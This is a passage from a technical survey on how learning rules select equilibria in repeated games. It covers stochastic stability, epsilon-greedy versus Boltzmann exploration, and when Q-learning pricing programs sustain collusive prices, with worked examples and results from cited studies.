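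Convergence to *some* equilibrium is easier to guarantee. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, asked how many of the original assumptions could be relaxed. They showed that only Nash equilibria are stochastically stable if the game is weakly acyclic (as in Young's model), each agent sometimes revises alone, and every equilibrium without randomisation is strict, meaning that any agent who deviates from it alone loses. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer dropped the requirement that all of these equilibria be strict. If best replies can always lead to a strict one, only strict equilibria are stochastically stable.

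These theorems do not identify which strict equilibrium will prevail. They also exclude agents that always revise at the same time, as pricing programs do if each chooses a new price in every period.

### Deliberate deviations

Exploration can also differ in which actions agents try. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, study two groups, such as workers and employers, whose members meet in pairs. Each member of a pair names a contract, and they earn its payoffs only if both name the same one. Under ordinary noise, an agent that deviates may name any contract, but under deliberate deviations it names only contracts that would give its own group at least as much as its current best reply if the other group came to accept them.

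Their example has three contracts. The last two columns give each contract's stochastic potential, which is the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at it. When the groups are the same size, the resistance of a transition is the fraction of one group that must deviate.

| Contract | Workers get | Employers get | Potential, ordinary noise | Potential, deliberate deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
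| 0 | 5 | 60 | 0.266 | 1.455 |
| 1 | 12 | 20 | 0.169 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 0.371 | 1.689 |

Ordinary noise selects contract 1, and deliberate deviations select contract 0. The move from contract 0 to contract 2 shows why the number of deviations needed differs so much between the two. Workers who earn 5 under contract 0 would switch to contract 2, which pays them 36, once 5/41 of employers (12%) offered it. Under ordinary noise, the change therefore takes the fewest deviations when employers mistakenly offer a contract that cuts their own payoff from 60 to 1. If deviations are deliberate, employers never do this, so workers have to demand contract 2 themselves, and employers accept it only when 60/61 of workers (98%) demand it.

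Each procedure corresponds to a solution from bargaining theory. Contract 0 is the Nash bargain, which maximises the product of the two payoffs (5 × 60 = 300, against 240 and 36). Contract 1 is the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could get, here one-third. Naidu and colleagues prove that deliberate deviations select the Nash bargain more generally when the groups are of equal size and the contracts are finely spaced. If the groups differ in size, the smaller one does better, because a large fraction of a small group is more likely to deviate at once by chance, and under deliberate deviations the group that causes the change gains from it.

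The overall exploration rate in this model is the same in every state, so requiring equal rates would rule out Bergin and Lipman's reversal but not this one. The assumption that deviations are deliberate fits strikes and lockouts, which are meant to move the other side, better than it fits a program that draws prices at random.

### Which restrictions on the noise can be justified

Bergin and Lipman allow two interpretations of their theorem. One is that using vanishing noise to choose among conventions is futile. The other, which they favour as a direction for research, is that an analyst must explain why agents deviate and derive the deviation rates from that explanation.

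*Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (van Damme and Weibull, 2002) models agents who can make mistakes less likely by incurring a control cost, which they weigh against the payoff they would lose. This implies lower mistake rates in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which supports the original prediction. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that the result depends on players considering payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not on control costs.

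In the stag hunt, agents at all-Stag earn 4, and one that strays loses 1.5. Agents at all-Hare earn 2.5, and one that strays loses all of it. If agents stray less where they would lose more, they stray less at all-Hare, which makes this risk-dominant convention even harder to leave. If they experiment less where they earn more, as in Bergin and Lipman's example, they stray less at all-Stag. In any symmetric two-action coordination game, an agent loses more by straying from the risk-dominant equilibrium, so a model in which larger losses make straying rarer will always favour that equilibrium.

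Van Damme and Weibull's reply is therefore persuasive for slips, which a careful agent tries to avoid. It is weaker for deliberate experiments, because an agent with poor earnings may have good reason to look for something better even when each attempt means a large loss.

The designer of a learning program chooses the form of its noise. Epsilon-greedy exploration ignores both earnings and losses, while Boltzmann exploration responds to estimated losses. Other rules respond to earnings, and *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) shows that the choice of such a rule can determine which players the selected equilibrium favours. An analyst with the code can read the rule directly, but would have to infer people's rules from their behaviour.

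## Q-learners without memory: when high prices survive and when they do not

For memoryless Q-learners, the choice between epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration can determine whether a high price survives in the long run. These programs cannot punish undercutting, but a high price can last because each program updates only its value estimate for the price it has just charged. In the first worked example (payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1), the estimates therefore stayed at 30 for the high price and 12 for the low price, although undercutting was worth 31.

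Collusion without punishment also appears in simulations. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated Q-learning firms in Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. The firms generally learned to collude, though usually not fully.

### Without exploration, any price can last

Xu and Zhao study two players who choose from the same ranked list of actions, such as prices from lowest to highest. They make four assumptions:

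- When both players choose the same action, they earn more the higher it is.
- When the actions differ, the player with the higher one loses and gets a fixed payoff, which is worse than any matched action brings.
- At every matched action above the lowest, some undercut pays more.
- A player never earns less because its rival chose a higher action.

The prisoner's dilemma meets these conditions, and so does price competition between sellers of identical goods if the possible prices are close enough together. Auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, the rival's bid or an amount in between also meet them, with low bids corresponding to high prices. In all these games, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose the most competitive action.

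Without exploration, a state is absorbing exactly when both players choose the same action, that action's Q-value equals the per-period payoff divided by 1 − δ, and every other action has a lower Q-value. Every price on the list has such states, and there are no cycles.

Prices cannot keep cycling. If a pair of different prices kept recurring, the seller with the higher price would keep losing, and its rating of that price would sink towards the value of losing for ever. Its rating of the lowest price always stays above that value, so it would switch to the lowest price. Play cannot keep moving between two matched prices either, because the sellers would sometimes switch at different times, and a pair of different prices would then keep recurring.

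This result depends on the assumptions about payoffs. Xu and Zhao give a small game in which one player earns the same from two actions and switches between them forever, never trying a third that would give a higher payoff. They offer it as a counterexample to a broader claim in Dolgopolov's published 2024 article.

### With epsilon-greedy exploration, only the Nash state lasts

Xu and Zhao prove that exactly one state, which they call the Nash state, is stochastically stable under epsilon-greedy exploration. In this state, both players charge the lowest price, and each player's Q-value for any other price equals the return from trying it once while the rival stays at the lowest price. In the worked example, the Q-value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for the low price and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the high price.

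A single exploratory move cannot get the programs out of this state. A program that tries the high price alone earns nothing, and its Q-value for that price stays at 9 because the update's target is also 9. The rival earns 4 that period, so its Q-value for the low price rises to 10.3 and then drifts back to 10. The high price's Q-value rises, from 9 to 9.3, only if both programs try it in the same period. Both then return to the low price, and this must happen four times before the high price has the higher Q-value.

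A single move is enough to leave any other absorbing state. At a high price, one program can try a profitable undercut, which raises its estimate for the undercut. At the low price, if a program still rates the high price at 9.3, trying the high price alone lowers that rating to 9.27. The harder part of the proof is showing that a series of such single moves can always reach the Nash state.

Programs that undercut each other in turn may not reach the lowest price, because exploration inflates the ratings of bad prices. Suppose a program earns 3 per period at its usual price, which it therefore rates at 30, and tries a price that earns only 1. The update moves the new price's rating towards 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, although charging that price for ever would be worth only 10. If the program later switches to this price, it may win every sale and still earn too little to sustain the rating. Both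 programs can then jump back to higher prices, and the undercutting starts again.

The Q-values do not cycle with the prices. A program adopts a price when that price has the highest Q-value and abandons it when its Q-value falls below another. The other Q-values have not changed in the meantime, because the program was not charging those prices. So, leaving ties aside, the abandoned price has a lower Q-value than when the program adopted it. Each round of undercutting and rebound therefore removes some of the inflation in the Q-values.

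Xu and Zhao turn this observation into a ranking of absorbing states. Let seller 2 make one exploratory undercut from a matched price above the lowest, and let both sellers then learn without exploring until they settle again. One of three things can happen:

1. On the way, seller 1 adopted and then abandoned some price below both the old and the new matched price. Its rating of the lowest such price has fallen.
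2. Seller 1 did not do this, and the sellers have settled at a lower price than before.
3. Seller 1 did not do this, and the sellers are back at the old price. Seller 2's rating of the undercut has risen.

Each of these counts as progress in the ranking, in that order of priority. The matched price can also rise, but only in the first case. There are finitely many states and each step leads to a strictly better-ranked one, so repeating the procedure eventually brings both sellers to the lowest price. Further single moves then bring the remaining Q-values to their Nash-state levels.

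The tree method completes the proof. If there are n absorbing states, the tree into the Nash state with the fewest exploratory moves has n − 1 arrows, each requiring one move. A tree into any other state needs an arrow out of the Nash state, which requires at least two moves, so its total is at least n.

The Nash state also passes Ellison's modified test, since its radius is at least 2 and its modified coradius is 1. The modified coradius is 1 because every intermediate state on the route can be left with one move. The expected wait to reach the Nash state is therefore at most of order 1/ε, whatever the learning rate and discount factor. But the constant multiplying 1/ε can be very large, and in Xu and Zhao's simulations it grows very rapidly as the discount factor rises.

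One reason is that, on the route used in the proof, only seller 2 explores. If seller 1 explores too, its trials of unprofitable prices restore the inflation that the undercutting removed. Counting exploratory moves doesn't measure how often this happens. Xu and Zhao point to a similar case in a market simulated by Lambin. The incumbent stops exploring once a rival enters, so only the entrant explores, and the two converge to the competitive price.

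The theorem allows the probability of trying a price to depend on its Q-value, as long as that probability stays between two fixed multiples of ε. This is consistent with Bergin and Lipman's point that rates which differ by a fixed factor lead to the same prediction. Boltzmann exploration violates the condition, and Xu and Zhao exclude it.

### Updating every price at once

Collusion between these programs depends on each one learning only about the price it charges. Xu and Zhao also consider programs that update the estimated value of every price in every period, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. They prove that these programs can end up only in the Nash state, even without exploration.

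In the worked example, when both programs charge the high price, each period's update now moves the low price's rating toward 31, although neither program charges the low price. The rating passes 30 after 28 periods instead of 28 exploratory trials, which may be very far apart. Once both programs switch to the low price, it always does better than the high price would have done, so they keep charging it.

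A seller can update in this way only if it can work out what it would have earned at the prices it did not charge. That is easy if it sees the rival's price and knows demand, and much harder otherwise. The theorem also covers only games with one equilibrium. Xu and Zhao cite simulated second-price auctions with three unequal bidders in which updating every bid *reduced* competition. Those auctions have several equilibria, and it is still unknown which one each updating method selects.

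### One prisoner's dilemma, two exploration rules

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to compare the two exploration rules exactly. Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, did this for a learning rate of 1 and no discounted future value in the update, so each Q-value is simply the last payoff that the action earned. The process then has 16 states. As epsilon-greedy exploration vanishes, the agents always end in mutual defection, and the share of time they spend cooperating shrinks roughly like ε/4. As Boltzmann exploration vanishes, they end in mutual cooperation if

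R − P > 2 × (P − S)

and in mutual defection if the inequality is reversed. When the two sides are equal, they cooperate one-third of the time.

Dolgopolov extended the analysis to other learning rates. One example has T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, with a learning rate of 0.8 and again no future value in the update.

Two absorbing states matter most. In the most robust cooperative state, both agents rate cooperation at 4 and defection at 1, the lowest rating defection can have. In the most robust state of mutual defection, which is the Nash state of this game, both rate defection at 1 and cooperation at 0. The table shows what happens if agent A tries defection once from the cooperative state.

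| Period | A plays | B plays | A's ratings afterwards (cooperate, defect) | B's ratings afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 1 | Defect (exploring) | Cooperate | 4, 4.2 | 0.8, 1 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 4, 1.64 | 0.8, 1 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0.8, 1.64 | 0.8, 4.2 |
| 4 | Defect | Defect | 0.8, 1.13 | 0.8, 1.64 |

A returns to cooperation in period 3, when its rating of cooperation is still 4, but B has already switched to defection. After that both agents defect, and their ratings of defection fall to 1. A single exploratory move therefore ends cooperation. The same happens from every other cooperative state, because B's rating of cooperation drops to 0.8 and its rating of defection is never below 1.

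From the state reached in the table, solo trials of cooperation earn 0 and reduce its rating from 0.8 to 0.16, then to 0.032 and so on, until it rounds to 0. Further solo trials change nothing. But if both agents try cooperation in the same period, each earns 4, and the rating jumps from 0 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. That exceeds 1, so they keep cooperating, and the rating climbs to 4.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the learners need one exploratory move to leave cooperation and two to leave the Nash state. The tree argument from the pricing game applies here too, so mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome.

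Boltzmann exploration changes the resistance of exploratory moves. At a low temperature τ, an agent tries an action whose Q-value is g below the best one with probability about exp(−g/τ). If ε is defined as exp(−1/τ), this probability is ε^g, so the move's resistance is g. When two agents explore in the same period, their resistances add up.

| | Leaving the cooperative state | Leaving the Nash state |
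|---|---|---|
| Exploratory moves needed | 1 | 2 |
| Cost, epsilon-greedy | 1 | 2 |
| Cost, Boltzmann | 4 − 1 = 3 | (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) = 2 |

The Boltzmann costs select cooperation because the lowest-cost tree into the Nash state can be changed into one that leads to the most robust cooperative state and costs 1 less. In the Nash tree, every other state uses its lowest-cost departure. Adding an arrow from the Nash state to that cooperative state adds a cost of 2, and deleting the cooperative state's own arrow removes a cost of 3. In the other cooperative states, at least one agent rates defection higher and the cost of leaving is lower, so deleting their arrows removes less.

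The example meets Dolgopolov's conditions. The ratings start within the range of the game's payoffs, one agent is more likely to explore from a given state than both are, and an agent is more likely to try an action when it rates that action higher. The table and the solo trials show that, when exploration is rare, the most likely exploratory move from any absorbing state other than the Nash state leads closer to the Nash state.

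### How the learning rate changes the answer

With a lower learning rate, agents in the Nash state may have to try cooperation together several times before they adopt it. Dolgopolov's 2021 working paper gives a closed-form condition for this case. Let q(l) be the rating of cooperation before the l-th joint trial:

q(l) = R − (1 − α)^(l−1) × (R − S)

Let z be the number of joint trials needed to raise the rating from S to at least P. For two agents with the same learning rate and temperature, the condition for cooperation under Boltzmann exploration is

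2 × [(P − q(1)) + (P − q(2)) + … + (P − q(z))] < R − P

At a learning rate of 0.8, one joint trial is enough, and the condition becomes 2 × (1 − 0) < 4 − 1. Whenever z is 1, the condition is the same as Waltman and Kaymak's inequality.

When z is larger than 1, the formula overstates the resistance to reaching cooperation. With α = 0.1 and the same payoffs, the agents need three joint trials, before which they rate cooperation at 0, 0.4 and 0.76. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.24) = 3.68, which exceeds 3 and so selects defection. But the pair can settle into an absorbing state after the first trial and another after the second. A tree that runs through these two states no longer includes their own lowest-resistance arrows, so their resistances of 0.6 and 0.24 are subtracted. Ellison's modified coradius makes the same correction. The total falls to 2.84, which selects cooperation.

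With these payoffs, the switch from cooperation to defection comes at a learning rate of about 0.13 under the formula and about 0.09 under the corrected count. Dolgopolov's broader conclusion still holds. For any payoffs, a low enough learning rate leads to defection, because the number of joint trials grows without limit.

Waltman and Kaymak simulated 50 pairs of agents for 500,000 periods, gradually reducing exploration, and recorded how many pairs cooperated in the last period.

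| S, P, R, T | Boltzmann, α = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Epsilon-greedy, α = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 9, 10 | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 3, 6, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Boltzmann results fit the theory closely. Dolgopolov's condition, corrected or not, selects cooperation in seven of the 16 settings, and at least 48 pairs cooperated in each of them. It selects defection in another seven, where at most one pair cooperated. In the remaining two settings the condition gives a tie, and nine pairs cooperated in one and ten in the other.

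The epsilon-greedy results match the theory's predictions only when the learning rate is high. With the first set of payoffs and a learning rate of 0.05, 48 of 50 pairs cooperated where the theory predicts defection, although Waltman and Kaymak call their predictions for this rule "quite robust". These runs show that the long-run prediction can be a poor guide to a single run. They do not contradict the theorem, because it concerns the constant-rate limit and the simulations used a declining schedule.

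### What a designer could exploit

The temptation payoff T does not appear in the Boltzmann condition. What an agent would earn by defecting does not affect its exploration until it has tried defecting, and at the most robust cooperative state its estimate of the value of defecting has fallen to P. In standard repeated-game theory, players who understand the game can sustain cooperation if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which depends on T but not on S. Dolgopolov points out that data from games with varied payoffs could therefore help distinguish these learners from strategic players.

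Dolgopolov also finds that a learning rate of 1 is never a bad choice for a designer who wants its program to reach cooperation, because it minimises the number of joint trials. A single seller can rule out cooperation by making its own program learn slowly enough.

The designer should also try to match the rival's temperature. The program with the higher temperature is more likely to end cooperation, while both must explore to restore it. Suppose one program in the worked game has twice the temperature of the other. In units of the lower temperature, the barrier to leaving cooperation is 3/2 = 1.5 and the barrier to leaving the Nash state is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the two outcomes tie. If the temperatures are further apart, defection prevails.

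Boltzmann exploration makes a high price harder to leave than epsilon-greedy exploration does. Xu and Zhao suggest that it inherently favours collusion, because it rarely tries competitive prices with very low ratings. At low learning rates, however, the effect is not enough to make cooperation stable in Dolgopolov's game.

That game leaves out future value, and including it could make the comparison favour high prices much more. In the pricing example with a discount factor of 0.9, the first undercut from the high price has a Boltzmann cost of 30 − 12 = 18, while returning from the Nash state takes four joint trials with a total cost of about 4.6. Neither paper has a theorem for this case, because Dolgopolov's update contains no future value and Xu and Zhao exclude Boltzmann exploration.

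## Q-learners with memory: conventions held up by punishment

A program that sees the last round's prices can punish an undercut, so high prices can persist even if the programs have learned what undercutting would bring. However, the programs still have to learn strategies that punish undercutting.

### Three equilibria with one round of memory

A learner with one round of memory faces four situations in the prisoner's dilemma: both players cooperated last round, both defected, only it cooperated, or only the other player did. A strategy assigns an action to each situation, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One in Symmetric Two-Player, Two-Action Games*, used computer algebra to find the pairs in which each strategy is a best reply to the other. Only three pairs can be equilibria for epsilon-greedy learners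 when exploration is rare, and in each, both players use the same strategy.

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| One cooperated, one defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Grim trigger is the one-round version of Harrington's pricing rule. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, differs from it only in the action it takes after mutual defection. This difference determines how play continues after an accidental defection. In the next table, player A defects by accident in round 1, and each cell gives A's action and then B's (C for cooperate, D for defect).

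| Round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | D, D | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| 3 | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| 4 | D, D | D, D | C, C |

Under always defect, a defection changes nothing because both players were already defecting. Under grim trigger, one stray defection by either player ends cooperation, which resumes only if both players stray into cooperating in the same round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players defect for one round after a stray defection and then cooperate again.

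Suppose the learners keep their strategies and explore at a rate ε of 10%. A grim-trigger pair then cooperates in 2.5% of rounds, and a win-stay, lose-shift pair in 82%. Lowering ε widens this gap, because the grim-trigger share is ε/4 while the win-stay, lose-shift share approaches 100%.

The short punishment is still enough to deter. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player that defects once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, which is worth 1.8 at a discount factor of 0.9. A player that defects in every round earns 4 and 1 alternately, worth about 25.8, whereas cooperation is worth 30. But a mild punishment only works on players who care enough about the future. When exploration is very rare, grim trigger requires only that δ exceed the standard threshold of (T − R)/(T − P), which is one-third in this game. Win-stay, lose-shift requires

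δ > (T − R)/(R − P)

which is one-half in this game.

Exploration at a noticeable rate shifts these thresholds. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2022) derives the exact conditions. In the game above, with a discount factor of 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium up to an exploration rate of about 25%. Grim trigger can fail because the players are too patient. If a player cooperates after mutual defection, there is a small chance that its partner happens to explore and cooperate in the same round, which would bring back a long spell of cooperation. A patient player finds this gamble worthwhile and abandons grim trigger. With T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2 and an exploration rate of 1%, this happens once the discount factor exceeds about 0.986.

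Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is missing from the list. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. The player that has just been exploited would do better to cooperate, which is worth 30 to it, than to retaliate, which is worth about 21. Learners that explore encounter this situation and can discover that cooperating is worth more.

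Meylahn and Janssen studied the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and hawk-dove, and found that win-stay, lose-shift is the only equilibrium pair possible in all three games. In hawk-dove, each player wants to be aggressive, but mutual aggression is the worst outcome. In the simulations of *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two Q-learners with strong memory and a high weight on the future both came to act like win-stay, lose-shift players. Otherwise they became tolerant of defection, and cooperation eventually broke down.

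### The pricing experiment of 2020

The founding experiment on learned punishment, by Calvano and colleagues, used a richer game than the prisoner's dilemma. It was partly a response to Waltman and Kaymak's Cournot simulations, in which firms without memory or foresight restricted output even more than firms with both. Firms without either cannot sustain collusion in equilibrium, so Calvano and colleagues suspected a failure to learn. In their own experiment, they therefore examined the programs' strategies as well as their prices.

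Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 offer products that are close but imperfect substitutes. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. In the one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 each. The programs choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The baseline setting, which later studies copied, has a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each experiment consists of 1,000 separate sessions.

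Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at the competitive profit and 100% at the monopoly profit. The programs reached about 85%, a profit of roughly 0.32 each per period. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed in cost or demand and when the market varied randomly.

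The forced-deviation test makes one program undercut its rival for one period by the most profitable amount. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication, the average price before the cut was 1.775, and the rival then lowered its price by 0.30 on average. Prices returned to normal after about five periods. The cut earned the deviating program an extra 0.035 in the first period and cost it 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

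This pattern of a short price war followed by a return to the high price resembles win-stay, lose-shift, but it does not establish that the pair is in equilibrium. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every possible combination of last-period prices led back to the same long-run prices, so the pair would have returned to them after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso count this against the punishment interpretation. On its own it is inconclusive, because two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every situation, yet are in equilibrium if they are patient enough. The stronger objection is still that most of the pricing programs had a profitable deviation they never tried.

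Q-learners with memory differ more clearly from win-stay, lose-shift when their partners change. Any two agents that follow that rule cooperate, whoever trained them. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, and the programs needed tens of thousands of periods to coordinate again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with learning switched off, and prices fell from about 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Even when the programs met a scripted grim-trigger seller that started at a high price and was ready to cooperate, 77% of them undercut it within four periods. These programs have therefore learned a convention between two particular partners, and sellers who often replaced their software would keep disrupting it.

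Punishment also appears in learners that don't use tables of Q-values. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, a method that adjusts a pricing rule and an estimate of its value together, to train programs that can set any price. His successful simulations show rewards and punishments that discourage deviations.

### A proven route from defection to cooperation

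Simulations show that learners can reach punishing strategies but do not explain how. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that one route exists. They assume self-play, meaning that both players choose their actions using the same Q-table, each seeing the last round from its own side. They also assume an optimistic start, in which cooperation is rated higher than experience with a defecting partner would justify.

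The route is easiest to follow in an example without exploration. The game has payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. After mutual defection, the initial Q-values are 20 for defecting and 15 for cooperating. After mutual cooperation, they are 26 for defecting and 25 for cooperating. Defecting also has the higher initial value after a mismatch, so the starting strategy is to always defect. Play begins just after a round of mutual defection.

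| Rounds | Both players | Effect on the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1–69 | Defect | After mutual defection, defecting falls from 20 to just under 15 |
| 70 | Cooperate | After mutual defection, cooperating rises from 15 to 16.1 |
| 71 | Defect | After mutual cooperation, defecting falls from 26 to just under 25 |
| 72 onward | Cooperate | After mutual cooperation, cooperating climbs towards 30 |

A short phase of *lose-shift* begins in round 70. This strategy cooperates after mutual defection and defects after everything else, so two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both had estimated the value of defecting after mutual cooperation at 26, but alternating forever is worth only 19.5, so the estimate falls. Once it drops below 25, the strategy becomes win-stay, lose-shift.

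The starting values must lie in certain ranges. The rating of cooperation after mutual defection must start between 10 and 19.5. The lower bound is the value of defecting together forever, and unless the rating starts above it, the players never stop defecting. The rating of cooperation after mutual cooperation must start between 19.5 and 30, and above the rating of defection after mutual defection. If it starts below 19.5, the players can keep alternating.

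Self-play makes this route much easier. Two copies with the same table switch to cooperation in the same round, whereas a separate learner that switched first would cooperate alone and earn nothing. Without exploration, the copies also never choose different actions, so their rule of defecting after a mismatch, which is what deters deviations, stays as it was in the starting table.

Bertrand and colleagues then add exploration and prove that, for small enough learning and exploration rates and from a suitable optimistic start, the learners reach either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with probability as close to 1 as desired. The time needed grows in proportion to 1/α. At small rates, exploratory moves are too rare, and each changes the ratings too little, to push the learners off the route. The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because lose-shift is not an equilibrium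 and players who use it cooperate only half the time. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the learners stay with either strategy, so it is not a result about stochastic stability.

The simulations agree with the theorem in a game whose payoffs are favorable to cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator gains a player only 0.2, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 more than mutual defection. Over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds at each setting, cooperation was most likely when both rates were small. When the players took their lower-rated action 20% of the time, they did not learn to cooperate in any run.

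Bertrand and colleagues also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. They could not set the network's initial ratings directly, so they first trained it for 500 iterations against a random opponent, which taught it always to defect. It then played against itself while exploration fell. Across several runs, the network reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations, but by a different route. It first learned to cooperate after a mismatch, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and only at the end returned to defecting after a mismatch, so it learned the punishment from experience. This test still relies on self-play, which Bertrand and colleagues consider the main limitation of their analysis.

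### Fluctuations that help cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn give each player its own table instead of using self-play. Their learners explore at a constant rate and use Expected SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that values the next situation by averaging over the actions the learner might take there, including exploratory ones. The paper compares three ways of learning, each from many random starting points.

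| How the players learn | Share that reaches win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Both switch at once to the best reply to the other's current strategy | At most 1/64 |
| Ratings move gradually, based on exact averages | At most about 40–50% |
| Ratings move gradually, based on sampled play | Over 80% |

The first row gives the basin of attraction of win-stay, lose-shift, meaning the share of the 256 strategy pairs from which mutual best replies lead to it. At most four pairs do, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate. Gradual learning makes the basin much larger, but the 40–50% in the second row requires a high discount factor and learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. At higher rates, more than half of the starting points lead to always defect.

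The third row differs from the second in that the players learn from a finite batch of rounds, 2,048 or 4,096 in the main runs. The game has no random payoffs, so batches differ because of which exploratory moves the players happen to make. An infinitely large batch would average out these differences, but in a finite one a player may see an unrepresentative sample of its partner's behaviour and change its strategy because of it.

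Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that these fluctuations help because they dislodge some strategies more easily than others. The share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing, while the shares in always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell. This explanation fits the logic of stochastic stability, but they offer it as a hypothesis and don't analyze the fluctuations formally. Meylahn and Schäfer have since directly studied the share of time spent in each strategy.

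Reaching high cooperation also took on the order of a million rounds for learners that updated after every round, and about a tenth as many for learners that updated in batches. An exploration rate of 30% led to little cooperation, while very low rates slowed learning. Cooperation was nearly universal across a large share of the settings tested, but Barfuss and Meylahn examined only two sets of payoffs and did not test Boltzmann exploration.

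Another way to obtain exact basins is to choose an algorithm that is easier to analyse. *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning*, a conference talk by Meylahn (2024), considers Arslan and Yüksel's Decentralized Q-learning, in which players coordinate their periods of exploration. The method converges in weakly acyclic games, and Meylahn shows that the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory is such a game. He also identifies the basin of every equilibrium, so the likelihood of collusion follows from the distribution of starting strategies. However, ordinary pricing programs do not coordinate their exploration, so their basins may be different.

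### A folk theorem for learners

With longer memories, learners have far more than three equilibria. The folk theorem of repeated games says that if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium with threats of punishment can support any combination of payoffs that is feasible and individually rational. A combination is feasible if the players can reach it by averaging over outcomes of the one-shot game. It is individually rational if each player gets more than its minmax value, the most it can secure when the others try to hold its payoff down. In the running prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 1, so equal average payoffs anywhere between 1 and 3 qualify.

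Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, extend this to learning programs that observe one another's actions. They show that strategies with finite memory can approximate any such combination of payoffs in a strict equilibrium, where every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. The memory needed depends on the target payoffs. They then consider independent epsilon-greedy Q-learners whose learning rate for each entry is γ/n, where γ is a small constant and n is the number of times that entry has been updated. For any desired probability below 1, learners that start with Q-values close enough to the equilibrium's, and with γ small enough, keep the equilibrium strategies for ever with at least that probability. They prove a similar result for a family of methods that includes gradient learning, where programs adjust the probabilities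 of their actions directly.

This is local convergence, so it does not identify which equilibrium learners will select. Learners inside the Q-learning neighbourhood already prefer the equilibrium actions in every situation. The theorem shows that further learning is unlikely to change those preferences, but it does not show that learners starting elsewhere would acquire them. Every strict equilibrium has such a neighbourhood, including always defect, so the theorem applies to competitive pricing as well as collusive pricing. It therefore supports the claim that collusion can persist once learners are close to it, which is weaker than Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' conclusion that collusion is "an inherent feature" of multi-agent reinforcement learning.

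They suggest that the relative sizes of the basins could act as a selection mechanism, but leave measuring them to future work. Basin sizes would give the probability of each convention for learners that start at random and then settle permanently. Permanent settling is plausible with a learning rate of γ/n, because each exploratory move changes the ratings less than the one before. With a constant learning rate, the effect of exploratory moves does not shrink in this way, and a convention with a small basin can still prevail if learners rarely leave it. Predicting the outcome then requires the transition costs between conventions or the stationary distribution. Xu and Zhao worked this out for memoryless learners, and Bertrand and colleagues consider it significantly harder for learners with memory.

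## Learners that explore less when they earn more

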